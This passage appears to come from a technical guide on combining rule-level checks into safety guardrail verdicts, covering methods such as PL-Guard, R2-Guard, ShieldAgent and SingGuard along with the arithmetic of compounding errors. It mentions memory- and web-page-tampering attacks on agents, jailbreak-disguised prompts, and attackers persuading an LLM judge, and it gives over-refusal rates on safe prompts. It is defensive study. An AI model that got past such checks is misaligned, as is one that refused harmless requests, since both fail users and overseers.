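Counting yes answers to the seven rules is even worse than counting clauses, because for several rules a yes is neither good nor bad on its own. Suppose a confirmed nurse asks about a patient, and the chatbot gives the patient's dose of one medicine and suggests pausing another once the prescriber has agreed. The answers to A through E are all yes, and the reply complies. The chest reply is a violation, but only its answer to F is yes. A system that flags replies with many yes answers would therefore flag the harmless reply first.

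Weights let some answers count more than others. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit that implements ten published checklist methods, lists weighted or unweighted scoring as one of the main differences between them. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), RocketEval reweights its yes-or-no items to produce a final score. A company could give the emergency clause a weight so large that no number of good answers elsewhere would make up for breaking it.

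But no set of weights on the seven answers can reproduce the chatbot's formula. Let d, e, f and g be the weights that a yes to D, E, F and G adds to the score, and suppose the system flags any reply that scores at least t. In these four replies, the answers to all other rules are no or not applicable.

| Reply | Yes answers | Score | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises stopping a medicine without mentioning the prescriber, and sends a user with no emergency symptoms to hospital | D, G | d + g | Violation |
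| Tells a user with emergency symptoms to consult the prescriber before any change, but doesn't mention emergency services | E, F | e + f | Violation |
| Advises stopping a medicine, but only after consulting the prescriber | D, E | d + e | Complies |
| Sends a user with emergency symptoms to hospital | F, G | f + g | Complies |

The scores of the two violations add up to d + e + f + g, and so do the scores of the two compliant replies. If the system flags both violations, that total is at least 2t, so at least one of the compliant replies must also score t or more, and the system flags it too. This holds for any weights, including negative ones. The developer could add an eighth input for "D and not E", but that means writing part of the formula by hand anyway. Mu and colleagues could use a weighted sum in Rule Based Rewards because a training reward only has to rank replies.

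### Writing the logic as code

The formula at the start of this section is already a valid line of Python. Unlike a model, the code always gives the same verdict for the same answers, and a developer can test it completely. Seven yes-or-no answers have 128 combinations, but testing each bracket separately takes only 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 cases, few enough for a clinician to read. A person can write the code, or a language model can search for a program that fits labelled examples.

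Mistakes tend to be in details such as converting the answers to true or false. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so if a check returns the word "no" and the developer forgets to convert it, the code treats it as a yes. The developer also has to convert B's third answer, "not applicable". Either true or false is safe in this formula, because B is "not applicable" only when A is no, which already makes the bracket false. The same would apply to (B or H) in the version for children.

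Sometimes an answer is missing because a check has timed out or a record isn't available. Lu and colleagues call a case decidable if the rules known to apply lead to one outcome, and underdetermined if missing context could change it. Code can determine which it is by computing the verdict with the missing answer set to yes and then to no. If the account lookup fails for the amlodipine reply, C is unknown. The reply violates the policy if C is no and complies if C is yes, so the case is underdetermined, and the company has to decide whether to block, delay or send the reply. If the reply had also told the user to stop her tablets without mentioning the prescriber, it would be a violation whatever the lookup showed, so the case would be decidable.

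Models are poor at recognising these cases by themselves. When Lu and colleagues asked models whether a post was decidable, the best macro-F1 was 64.5, compared with 88.9 for the experts. Random guessing between the two answers would score about 50. Giving the models the relevant rules changed their scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, so not having the rules wasn't the main problem.

### Turning uncertain answers into a probability

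The code needs a yes or no from each check, but many checks can also return a probability. Probabilistic logic uses those probabilities in the formula instead of first rounding them to yes or no. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the simpler versions.

PL-Guard starts with a list of facts that matter to the policy, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the reply refuses it. For each fact, it asks a language model to answer True or False and reads the probability the model assigns to each word. It divides the probability of True by the combined probability of True and False, which excludes any probability the model assigned to other words. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, combines the results according to the policy's rules.

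In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the main model refuses. PL-Guard gives a probability of 0.867 that the reply is a refusal and 0.621 that the context is harmless. The rule for an unnecessary refusal requires both, so ProbLog multiplies the probabilities and gets about 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard prompts the main model to answer the question.

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. They compared it with a model that had the policy in its prompt and with a single judgment of the reply. The main model rewrote the replies that each guardrail flagged, and a separate language model judged the final versions.

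| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Single judgment | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the single judgment, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but caused 23 more refusals of safe prompts. Whether that is an improvement depends on the product. PL-Guard took about 30 seconds per prompt, slightly less than the single judgment, though both times include writing the replies. Making the policy more detailed, from 4 facts to 16, cut harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, but going to 24 made no further difference.

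The intermediate numbers also make some failures easier to explain. When a user asked how to get another person's official record, PL-Guard gave a probability of only 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. Their product is 0.006, so PL-Guard kept the reply. ProbLog multiplied correctly, but the facts it started from didn't cover privacy well. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about other people's records and whether the user has permission to see them.

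PL-Guard compares its threshold with the highest probability of any single rule, not with the probability that at least one rule holds. Suppose each of the chatbot's three brackets has a probability of 0.3. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. That is above a threshold of 0.5, but the highest single probability is still 0.3, so the two methods give different verdicts. Chatterji and colleagues chose the highest single probability because a detailed policy has many rules, and many weak scores can add up to a high one with little evidence of any particular violation.

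If the probabilities were accurate, though, 0.66 would be the right number for the chatbot, since a breach of any clause is a violation. The better argument for using the strongest rule is that PL-Guard's scores are uncalibrated. Facts scored 0.3 may not be true 30% of the time, and a set of small scores could be mostly noise.

### Deciding first or multiplying first

A developer who has a probability for each answer can either turn each one into a yes or no and then apply the formula, or multiply the probabilities and apply a threshold to the product. The two methods can disagree even with the same threshold.

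Suppose that a reply has a probability of 0.9 for A (it states a prescription dose) and 0.8 for B (the dose is for a particular person). The account system is down, so the company has to estimate C as well, and gets a probability of 0.1 that the operator has confirmed the user as a clinician. With a threshold of 0.7 on each answer, A is yes, B is yes and C is no, so the reply breaks the dose clause. If the three answers are independent, the probability that it breaks the clause is

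0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.648.

A threshold of 0.7 on that product lets the reply through.

Answers are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. A and B aren't independent, because a reply can't apply a dose to someone without stating a dose. If 0.8 is the overall probability that B is yes, it already accounts for the possibility that the reply states no dose, and multiplying it by A's 0.9 counts that possibility twice. The probability that A and B are both true is then 0.8, and the result for the whole bracket is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is over the threshold. If 0.8 is instead the probability that B is yes *given that the reply states a dose*, then 0.9 × 0.8 is correct for A and B, and the result for the bracket is still 0.648. The developer needs to know which of these probabilities the model's 0.8 represents.

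C could also be related to the other answers, for example if the chatbot gives doses more readily to people who write like clinicians. Without any assumption about how the answers are related, the probability that the reply breaks the clause could be between 0.6 and 0.8, so the verdict can depend entirely on the assumption chosen.

Multiplication also makes the verdict depend on how finely the clause is split. Five conditions with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.59, so a threshold of 0.7 would let the reply through even though it very likely meets each condition. Deciding each answer first discards its uncertainty, which can flag a reply too easily. If A and B were both at 0.71 and C was at 0.29, all three answers would count towards a violation, even though the product for A, B and not-C is only 0.36.

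In the original example, the reply gets through more because of the threshold than because of the multiplication. If 0.648 is accurate, letting the reply through means accepting nearly a two-in-three chance that it gives a stranger a personal dose of a prescription medicine. A medical company would surely block it. The threshold for a multiplied score should usually be lower than the threshold for a single answer, and the company should choose it using labelled replies.

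### Adding rules about how the answers are related

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) starts with the same kind of multiplication but adds rules about which answers go together. Its classifiers give a probability for each category of harm and for "unsafe" overall. Of its 52 logical rules, 35 link a category directly to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". The other 17 link categories to each other, such as "self-harm instructions implies self-harm". More important rules have higher weights.

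R2-Guard then scores every combination of true and false for the categories and the verdict. Kang and Li call each combination a possible world. The system multiplies the classifiers' probabilities to get a starting score for each world, then multiplies that score by e^w for every rule of weight w that the world satisfies. The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the worlds in which it is unsafe, divided by the total score of all the worlds.

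An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A classifier gives a text a probability of 0.45 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe. The only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 1. Since e is about 2.72, the four worlds score as follows.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Starting score | Satisfies the rule? | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216 | Yes | 0.587 |
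| Yes | No | 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.234 | No | 0.234 |
| No | Yes | 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.264 | Yes | 0.718 |
| No | No | 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286 | Yes | 0.777 |

The unsafe worlds total 1.305 out of 2.316, so the probability that the text is unsafe rises from 0.48 to 0.56. Kang and Li give a longer example in which a woman wants to hurt herself after a sexual encounter while drunk. No classifier score reached 0.5, but the rules raised the probability of "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.63.

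Kang and Li compared R2-Guard with an ensemble that took the highest score from the same classifiers, which makes this a fairly clean test of the combination logic. Averaged over six datasets, R2-Guard scored 0.882 on AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The ensemble scored 0.833 and Llama Guard 0.772. The ensemble with only the direct rules scored 0.841, so most of the improvement came from adding the rules that link categories to each other. The largest gain, from 0.642 to 0.781, was on TwinSafety, a dataset that Kang and Li wrote themselves.

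R2-Guard also detected 98.7% of harmful prompts disguised with jailbreak methods, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble. But that test contained only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The computation needed to check every world grows quickly, because n variables have 2ⁿ worlds and 20 variables have over a million. Kang and Li's faster version groups related categories and works through one group at a time. Its average AUPRC was also 0.882.

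Soft weights would be a strange choice for the health chatbot's main formula. The policy defines a response as a violation if it advises stopping a medicine without mentioning the prescriber, so such a response can't comply. The developer could push the probability that it complies towards zero by giving the rule a very large weight, but the result would be close to the original formula. Weights are more useful for facts that usually go together, or for rules that might be wrong.

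ShieldAgent, introduced by Chen, Kang and Li (2025) in *SHIELDAGENT*, checks the actions of AI agents against rules that GPT-4o extracts from policy documents. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these rules may be inaccurate, and that treating every one as absolute can cause many false alarms. They therefore learn a weight for each rule from labelled or simulated examples, so that an unreliable rule can have less influence.

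When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the rules for that type of action, uses tools to decide whether each relevant fact is true, and then checks the rules with code. Unlike PL-Guard and R2-Guard, it settles the facts before calculating a probability, and the remaining uncertainty is about how much each rule should count. It adds up the weights of the rules that would be satisfied if the agent took the action, does the same for not taking it, and converts both totals into probabilities. It allows the action only if the probability of taking it minus the probability of not taking it is at least a threshold, ε.

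For example, suppose an agent is about to email a patient's test results without the patient's consent. A rule with a weight of 2 requires consent, and a rule with a weight of 0.5 requires the agent to complete its tasks. Sending the email satisfies only the second rule, while holding it back satisfies only the first. The probability of sending is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2), or about 0.18, and the probability of holding back is about 0.82. The first probability minus the second is about −0.64, so ShieldAgent blocks the email if ε is zero.

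Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on their own benchmark, built from web agents under attacks that tampered with either the agent's memory or the web pages it visited. They compared ShieldAgent with a single judgment by GPT-4o and with a simple "or", in which GPT-4o checked every rule and any violation caused a flag.

| Attack and method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Broken rules identified |
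|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: single judgment | 73.3% | 7.6% | 31.5% |
| Memory: any broken rule | 82.0% | 18.1% | 69.0% |
| Memory: ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 87.5% |
| Web pages: single judgment | 75.8% | 6.6% | 31.5% |
| Web pages: any broken rule | 81.6% | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Web pages: ShieldAgent | 91.7% | 4.0% | 92.7% |

Checking each rule made GPT-4o more accurate but more than doubled its false-alarm rate. An "or" over many rules produces a false alarm whenever any one of the checks does, so the checks must be very reliable. ShieldAgent had fewer false alarms than either alternative, but it also had search tools, a memory of earlier checks and two models fine-tuned for the job, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from weighting the rules and how much came from getting better answers.

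## How compliance with the whole follows from compliance with the parts

The combination logic gives a verdict on one reply at a time. A company also needs to know how often, across thousands of replies, the chatbot complies with the whole policy and how often the combined check is wrong. It may have figures only for individual clauses, because different people tested different clauses on different replies. The arithmetic is similar for both rates, but the results can be very different. A chatbot that rarely breaks its policy can have a guardrail that misses most violations, and improving the guardrail doesn't make the chatbot write fewer bad replies.

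### How often the chatbot complies

Suppose testers find that 99% of the chatbot's replies comply with the dose clause, 98% with the stopping clause and 97% with the emergency clause. In 10,000 replies, that makes 100, 200 and 300 violations. Joint compliance, the share of replies that violate no clause, depends on how many of these violations occur in the same replies.

With as much overlap as possible, every reply that breaks the dose or stopping clause is also one of the 300 that break the emergency clause. Joint compliance is then 97%. It can't be higher, because those 300 replies are violations whatever happens with the other clauses. With no overlap, there are 600 bad replies and joint compliance is 94%. It can't be lower, because there are only 600 violations to spread around. In general, for n clauses with violation rates v₁ to vₙ,

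1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ≤ joint compliance ≤ 1 − (the largest v).

The upper bound equals the lowest compliance rate of any clause. If the violation rates add up to more than 100%, the lower bound is zero.

If the violations are independent, joint compliance is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 94.1%. That means 589 bad replies, nearly as many as with no overlap, because rare independent events seldom coincide. Real violations may overlap more, for example if a jailbreak makes the chatbot break all the rules at once. They may overlap less if most replies deal with either a dose or an emergency but not both.

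The range widens as the policy grows. Ten clauses with 99% compliance each give a joint rate between 90% and 99%. To promise 99% joint compliance without assuming anything about overlap, a company needs the ten violation rates to add up to no more than 1%, or 0.1% each on average.

All the rates have to be shares of the same set of replies. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies go to users with emergency symptoms, and 3% of those replies fail to mention emergency services. A tester who looked only at emergencies would report 97% compliance, but the rate to use in the formula is 99.85%, because only 0.15% of all replies break the clause. If compliance were instead 97% across all replies, the chatbot would be failing in 60% of emergencies. The company could miss this if it looked only at a joint rate of 94% or more, so it should check the rate for emergencies as well as the rate for all replies.

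If the same people label the same replies for all three clauses, the company doesn't need bounds, because it can count the replies that violate none of the clauses.

### How well multiplication predicts real results

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions at a time and used code to check whether they followed each one. The 36 types of instruction included writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a particular letter and making each sentence longer than the last. These were general instructions about text, not safety rules, and Vasileva tuned them to be challenging. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice, but they can be used to test how compliance with the parts combines.

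When given eight instructions, the models followed each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva's explanation is that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of following all the instructions is roughly the product of the chances of following each one. The average correlation between two instructions was only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship.

But 0.407 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The models followed all eight instructions about 75 times as often as that product predicts.

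Part of the gap comes from averaging before multiplying. Suppose one model follows 70% of instructions and another follows 10%, so the average is 40%. Raising 40% to the eighth power gives 0.07%. But the better model follows all eight instructions 5.8% of the time and the worse one almost never does, so the true average is about 2.9%. The models Vasileva tested differed by about this much. When given eight instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 12.1% of them and GPT-5.5 followed 80.2%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging the results gives a prediction of about 1.5%. Differences between models therefore explain some of the gap, but 1.5% is only about a quarter of 5.7%.

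Multiplying the rates for single instructions also underestimates how often some individual models follow all of them. With five instructions, Claude 4.7 Opus followed each one 80.2% of the time. If these successes were independent, it would follow all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least half the time. With six instructions, GPT-5.5 followed each one 85.8% of the time, which would give 40% for all six, but it also followed all six at least half the time.

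Differences between prompts could explain some of this, in the same way as differences between models. Across all prompts, models obeyed a ban on one word 90% of the time but produced a palindromic pattern of sentence lengths only 14% of the time, so they were much more likely to follow every instruction in a prompt that happened to contain easy ones. It isn't clear how much this matters with eight instructions, because Vasileva reports that success rates on easy and hard prompts had already fallen to the same low level by five or six.

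Failures also cluster within responses. A response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every instruction that depends on that number. Models also had to put their answers inside tags. When a model left the tags out, the scoring code checked its whole response, including any reasoning, and many instructions failed together. For a given average failure rate, clustering leaves more responses with no failures.

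Even a small correlation between successes makes success on all eight instructions much more likely. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated successes, a 40.7% success rate per instruction and a correlation of 0.067 would give complete success about 0.5% of the time, over six times the rate if successes were independent.

Vasileva also compared the actual results with a prediction that assumed independence. The gap shrank from 26 percentage points with one instruction to about 1 point with twelve, but this isn't strong evidence for independence. With one instruction there is nothing to multiply, so the 26-point gap must have another cause, probably the use of pass rates averaged over prompts of all lengths. With twelve instructions, the predicted rate is so close to zero that a 1-point gap could still be a large proportional error.

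Multiplication was more accurate in *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which added instructions such as a maximum line length to existing coding problems. On practical programming tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction 88.8% of the time. Multiplying predicts 55% for five instructions, and the actual rate was 46.8%. On contest problems, GPT 5 followed a single instruction 82.2% of the time, which predicts 37% for five, and the actual rate was 41.0%. Each comparison covers one model on one type of task, and the prediction was roughly right in both, though too high in the first and too low in the second.

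The prediction for Claude 4 Opus may have been too high because adding instructions can make each one harder to follow. In Vasileva's test, average compliance with each instruction fell from about 71% with one instruction to 40.7% with eight. If a company tests the dose clause alone in a chatbot's prompt, the compliance rate it measures may therefore not hold once the rest of the policy is added. It should test every clause with the full prompt in place.

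Letting a model try again helps less than it would if its attempts were independent. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt followed every instruction. At best, this raised success rates by 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent attempts would have raised them by 51 to 54. The models wrote different responses but tended to repeat the same failures. A health chatbot that rewrites a flagged reply may also give the same bad advice in different words.

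### How errors build up in the combined check

Because the three clauses are joined by "or", their false alarms accumulate. Suppose that, among replies that comply with the whole policy, the dose check wrongly flags 1%, the stopping check 2% and the emergency check 1%. The combined false-alarm rate is between 2%, if the false alarms overlap completely, and 4%, if they never overlap. If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99), or 3.95%. Ten checks that each wrongly flag 1% of compliant replies could together flag as many as 10%.

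With the 2% base rate and 90% recall used earlier, precision falls from 48% to 31% when the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 4%.

Within a clause, "and" causes the opposite problem. The dose check catches a violation only if its answers to A (a prescription dose), B (for a particular person) and C (a confirmed clinician) are all right. If each answer is right 95% of the time on replies that break the clause, and the errors are independent, recall is 0.95³, or 85.7%. Without independence, recall could be anywhere between 85% and 95%. If C comes from an account lookup that is always right, and errors on A and B are independent, recall rises to 90.3%.

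In return, "and" prevents some false alarms. If a reply to a member of the public contains no dose and isn't about a particular person, the dose check flags it only if both A and B are wrong. If the reply instead gives the usual dose range of a prescription medicine, A is correctly yes and C is correctly no, so an error on B alone causes a false alarm. The false-alarm rate of a clause therefore depends on how many replies come close to breaking it. A test set of obviously harmless replies will make that rate look too low.

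Because the clauses are joined by "or", a false alarm from one check can also hide a violation missed by another. If the dose check misses a personal dose and the emergency check wrongly flags the same reply, the verdict is correct for the wrong reason. Testers who look only at verdicts would credit the dose check with catching a violation it missed.

### Adding a second check

A developer might want to add a general language model as a second opinion on the formula's verdict. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj prove a theorem about such additions for AI agents, using "gate" to mean a check that decides whether an agent's work is finished. If work has to pass a second gate as well as the original one, the rate of false accepts (defective work that passes) can't rise, and the rate of false rejects (sound work that is rejected) can't fall.

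Any defective work that passes both gates would also have passed the original gate alone, so adding a second gate can only remove false accepts. Any sound work that the original gate rejects still fails, so the second gate can only add false rejects.

A reply passes both gates when neither check flags it, so joining the gates with "and" means joining their flags with "or". In the earlier table of 10,000 replies, the classifier missed 20 violations and raised 490 false alarms. If the company adds any second check this way, the two checks together will miss at most 20 violations and raise at least 490 false alarms on the same replies.

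The theorem holds even if the second gate is inaccurate or dishonest. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a language model can safely judge work alongside a check written in code. An attacker who gets the model to approve bad work still has to get past the code. If approval from either gate were enough, the inequalities would reverse and the attacker would only have to persuade the model. The paper's software doesn't allow gates to be combined that way.

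The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. A second gate that accepts everything has no effect, while one that rejects everything removes all false accepts but also blocks every good output. The theorem also applies only to a fixed set of outputs, whereas many guardrails make the chatbot write another reply after a rejection. If a gate misses 10% of bad replies, its errors are independent, and the chatbot makes up to three attempts at a question, all of them bad, there is a 27% chance that one gets through. With retries, a second gate could even increase the number of bad replies that users see. It might reject a good reply that the original gate would have passed, and the next attempt might be a bad reply that both gates miss.

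Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, tested how extra checks affect accuracy on real prompts. GLiGuard is a small guardrail model that judges at once whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 harm categories it belongs to and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. They tried letting a harm category or a jailbreak strategy override a "safe" answer. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on five sets of prompts. The table gives the average and two of the individual results.

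| What can make the verdict "unsafe" | Average F1 | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety answer only | 87.0 | 73.0 | 93.4 |
| Safety answer or harm category | 87.7 | 69.0 | 97.7 |
| Safety answer or jailbreak strategy | 87.2 | 70.3 | 95.6 |
| Any of the three | 87.3 | 66.9 | 98.7 |

On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clear-cut safety tests, using all three signals raised F1 by 5.3 points. On OpenAI Moderation, it lowered F1 by 6.1 points, which Zaratiana and colleagues attribute to false alarms on borderline prompts. This fits the theorem, since an extra way to flag a prompt can't lower recall but can add false alarms. The averages are so close that the choice of signals depends more on which test set resembles the product's traffic. Zaratiana and colleagues report only F1 for these combinations, so a company that cares much more about recall than about false alarms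 can't read the trade-off directly from the results.

GLiGuard also has an override in the other direction, which changes the verdict on a reply to "safe" if it detects that the reply refuses the user's request. This override can reduce recall, although Zaratiana and colleagues describe their overrides as only adding to it. For example, a reply that says "I can't diagnose you" and then tells a man with chest tightness to wait a few weeks could count as a refusal, and the override would cancel a correct flag.

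### Checks that fail together

Companies often use several checks for the same violation, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Eslamimehr (2026) shows in *SAGE* that if a violation gets through only when every check misses it, the combined miss rate can't be higher than the lowest individual miss rate. If the checks are independent, the combined rate is at most the product of their miss rates. For example, three independent checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 0.1%.

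For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the exact figure is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 3.7%, almost four times the 1% for independent checks.

Overlapping errors reduce false alarms when "or" joins several clauses, and they reduce misses when one clause needs several correct answers. But they do harm when the checks are supposed to back each other up.

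| Arrangement | Error | Most overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clauses joined by "or", with false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 1% | False alarms | 2% | 3.95% | 4% |
| Three answers joined by "and", each right 95% of the time | Missed violations | 5% | 14.3% | 15% |
| Two checks for the same violation, each missing 10% | Violations missed by both | 10% | 1% | 0% |

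Eslamimehr also considers a shared cause of failure, such as a language that none of the checks handles well. Suppose this cause is present for at most a share γ of violations, and that the checks are independent for the rest. In the worst case, every check misses every violation that the shared cause affects. The combined miss rate is therefore at most

γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the separate miss rates).

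If γ is 2% and three checks each miss 10% of the other violations, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.1%. Ten checks would lower it to about 2.0%, but more checks can't bring it below 2%. Some of the checks might still work when the shared cause is present, so the true rate could be lower, but a developer can't promise that on these assumptions. To promise a miss rate below 2%, the developer has to reduce γ.

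Eslamimehr recommends using checks from different companies, with different training data and separate policy documents. For the health chatbot, running three models on rule F wouldn't help much if all three used the same list of emergency symptoms and it left out chest tightness on exertion. A clinician who reads some of the conversations without the list might notice the omission. Adding different checks still has the drawback described in the theorem, because if any one check can flag a reply, each may add its own false alarms.

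### Violations that no rule covers

The discussion so far covers compliance with the written clauses. Passing every rule guarantees that a reply meets the policy's intent only if every unsafe reply breaks at least one rule. The earlier reply that recommended herbal tea to an inhaler user breaks none of the seven rules, so it would get through even if every rule were judged correctly.

Every unsafe reply either breaks a written clause or falls into the coverage gap, so

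share of unsafe replies ≤ share that break a clause + share in the coverage gap.

With the violation rates used earlier, at most 6% of replies break a clause. If another 1% are unsafe in ways that no clause covers, at most 7% are unsafe. The true share could be lower because some replies break a clause without being unsafe, such as one that recommends a same-day appointment to a user who doesn't need an ambulance. It can't be lower than 1%, however well the chatbot follows the clauses.

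The gap becomes more important once a guardrail is in place. If the guardrail catches 90% of clause violations, the ones it misses make up at most 0.6% of the chatbot's replies. Adding the 1% in the gap brings the total to at most 1.6%. Raising recall to 99% would reduce that only to 1.06%. Adding a clause that covered half the gap, also with 90% recall, would reduce it to 1.15% and might be easier than raising recall. But the company first has to know what is in the gap. The checks don't show this, so people have to read replies that passed and compare them with the policy's original purpose.

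Gaps appear even in rules that look precise. One of Vasileva's instructions asked for a fixed number of code blocks, and the blocks were empty in 82.4% of the responses that passed. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a gate that required seven headings in a runbook, a document that explains how to operate a system. The gate passed a runbook with all seven headings and no text under them, until they added a rule that each heading must have text beneath it.

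Another of their gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for the kinds of citation in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unlisted series of law reports. Rule A could fail in the same way, because it relies on a list of prescription medicines. If the chatbot gave a dose of a newly approved medicine that wasn't on the list, the answer to A would be no.

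Good test results don't show that such gaps are gone. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished pieces of work and used the results to find and repair 47 faulty gates. After the repairs, none of 209 damaged versions got through. When they kept the gates fixed and tried new types of damage, 23.3% got through. The gates had become good at catching the types of damage the researchers had used to improve them. A company that keeps testing its rules on the same examples could likewise get good results while gaps remain.

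Judging each message separately can also create a coverage gap. Suppose a user asks about a blood-pressure medicine, and the chatbot replies that doctors usually prescribe 5 mg a day for people at moderate risk and 10 mg for people at high risk. This states a dose, but not for a particular person, so the answer to B is no. The user then gives his age and blood-pressure readings and asks which group he is in, and the chatbot replies that he is in the high-risk group. This message contains no dose, so the answer to A is no. Each message complies with all three clauses, but together they tell the user his own dose of a prescription medicine.

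Compliance rates for single messages can't reveal this, even at 100%. The bounds on joint compliance apply to ten messages just as they do to ten clauses, but only if a conversation is acceptable whenever every message in it is. To catch the blood-pressure example, a check has to apply A and B to the conversation so far. Both answers are then yes, and the conversation breaks the dose clause unless the operator has confirmed that the user is a clinician.

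Reading the whole conversation takes more computation as the conversation gets longer, and it can change the verdict on a reply in either direction. For example, the chatbot might tell a user to consult her prescriber before changing anything, then suggest several messages later that she pause her tablets. The later message breaks the stopping clause on its own but might comply when read with the rest of the conversation. The clinicians who wrote E would have to decide how far back a referral can be and still count.

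## Checking rules one at a time or together

The health chatbot's formula works the same way however the developer gets its seven answers. The obvious method is to call the model once per rule. The developer could also put all the rules in one prompt and ask for every answer at once, which is cheaper, but the other rules may distract the model as it checks each one. Two other methods get separate answers from a single pass through a model. One puts all the rules in a single input but makes the model process each rule separately. The other trains a small classifier that has one output per rule and doesn't take the policy as input.

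### Counting the calls

Rule C (has the operator confirmed that the user is a clinician?) can be checked by looking at the account record, so only six of the seven rules need a model. Checking those six separately takes six model calls per reply. If the developer runs the calls at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest one, but the company still pays for all six.

The formula makes some of these calls unnecessary. B matters only if the answer to A is yes, E only if D is yes, and G only if F is yes. For a reply about hay fever, the developer can ask A, D and F, get three noes and stop. If 10% of replies state a prescription dose, 5% advise stopping a medicine and 5% go to users with emergency symptoms, the average is 3 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 3.2 calls per reply. Replies that need a second round of calls take longer, though F can run while the chatbot is still writing because it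 depends only on what the user wrote.

Skipping these calls never changes the verdict, since the bracket is already false, but it leaves gaps in the records. A developer who later wants to know how often the chatbot mentions the prescriber would have no answer to E for most replies.

Each separate call also processes the conversation again. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. If the conversation and instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each question with its definitions takes 150, six calls process 6 × 2,150 = 12,900 tokens. One call with all six questions processes 2,000 + (6 × 150) = 2,900 tokens.

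| Method | Passes through a model | Input tokens | Work needed to change one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per rule | 6, or about 3.2 with skipping | 12,900, or about 6,900 with skipping | Edit one question and retest it |
| All rules in one prompt | 1 | 2,900 | Edit the prompt and retest all six rules, since the new wording may affect other answers |
| Packed pass that keeps rules apart | 1 | 2,900 | Edit one question and retest it |
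| Classifier with one output per rule | 1 | 2,000 or fewer | Make new training data, retrain the classifier and retest all six outputs |

With any of these methods, false alarms on different clauses still add up.

### Keeping rules apart in one pass

SingGuard is a family of guardrail models for text and images from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) say in *SingGuard* that checking content against each block of rules separately was more reliable than using one joint prompt, where unrelated rules diluted the evidence and the model missed violations. But a separate pass for every block was too slow for live use, so they developed the Rule Isolation Mask.

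A language model interprets each token by drawing on other tokens, a process called attention. Normally a token can draw on everything before it. An attention mask is a grid of ones and zeros that sets which tokens each token can draw on. The Rule Isolation Mask works as follows:

1. The shared content comes first: the instructions, any images and the conversation.
2. The rules come next, each followed by a space for its own answer. For the chatbot, the input would be the conversation, rule A, answer A, rule B, answer B, and so on.
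3. The mask lets each rule and its answer draw on the shared content and on their own earlier tokens. It blocks them from drawing on any other rule or answer.
4. Every rule gets position numbers as if it came straight after the content. If the conversation ends at position 1,999, all six rules start at position 2,000. Without this step, the model would treat the last rule as further from the conversation than the first.
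5. The model produces all the answers in parallel, and software splits them into separate results.

The model processes the conversation only once, as Sparrow's classifier did. Each answer should be almost identical to the one a separate call would give, because the model uses the same tokens in the same positions. This makes it plausible that the method is "near-lossless", as Bai and colleagues describe it, but they give no accuracy figures comparing it with separate calls or with a joint prompt. Their claim that separate checks are more reliable is therefore based on what they observed in practice.

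The SingGuard paper reports that with 30 active rules, the mask made the two-billion-parameter model more than five times faster on images and text than checking each rule independently. The gain is larger when the shared content is long. The paper doesn't compare the mask's speed with that of a joint prompt, which would process about the same number of tokens. Running the 30 separate checks as one batch also saves time, but the model still processes the content 30 times unless the software stores and reuses that work.

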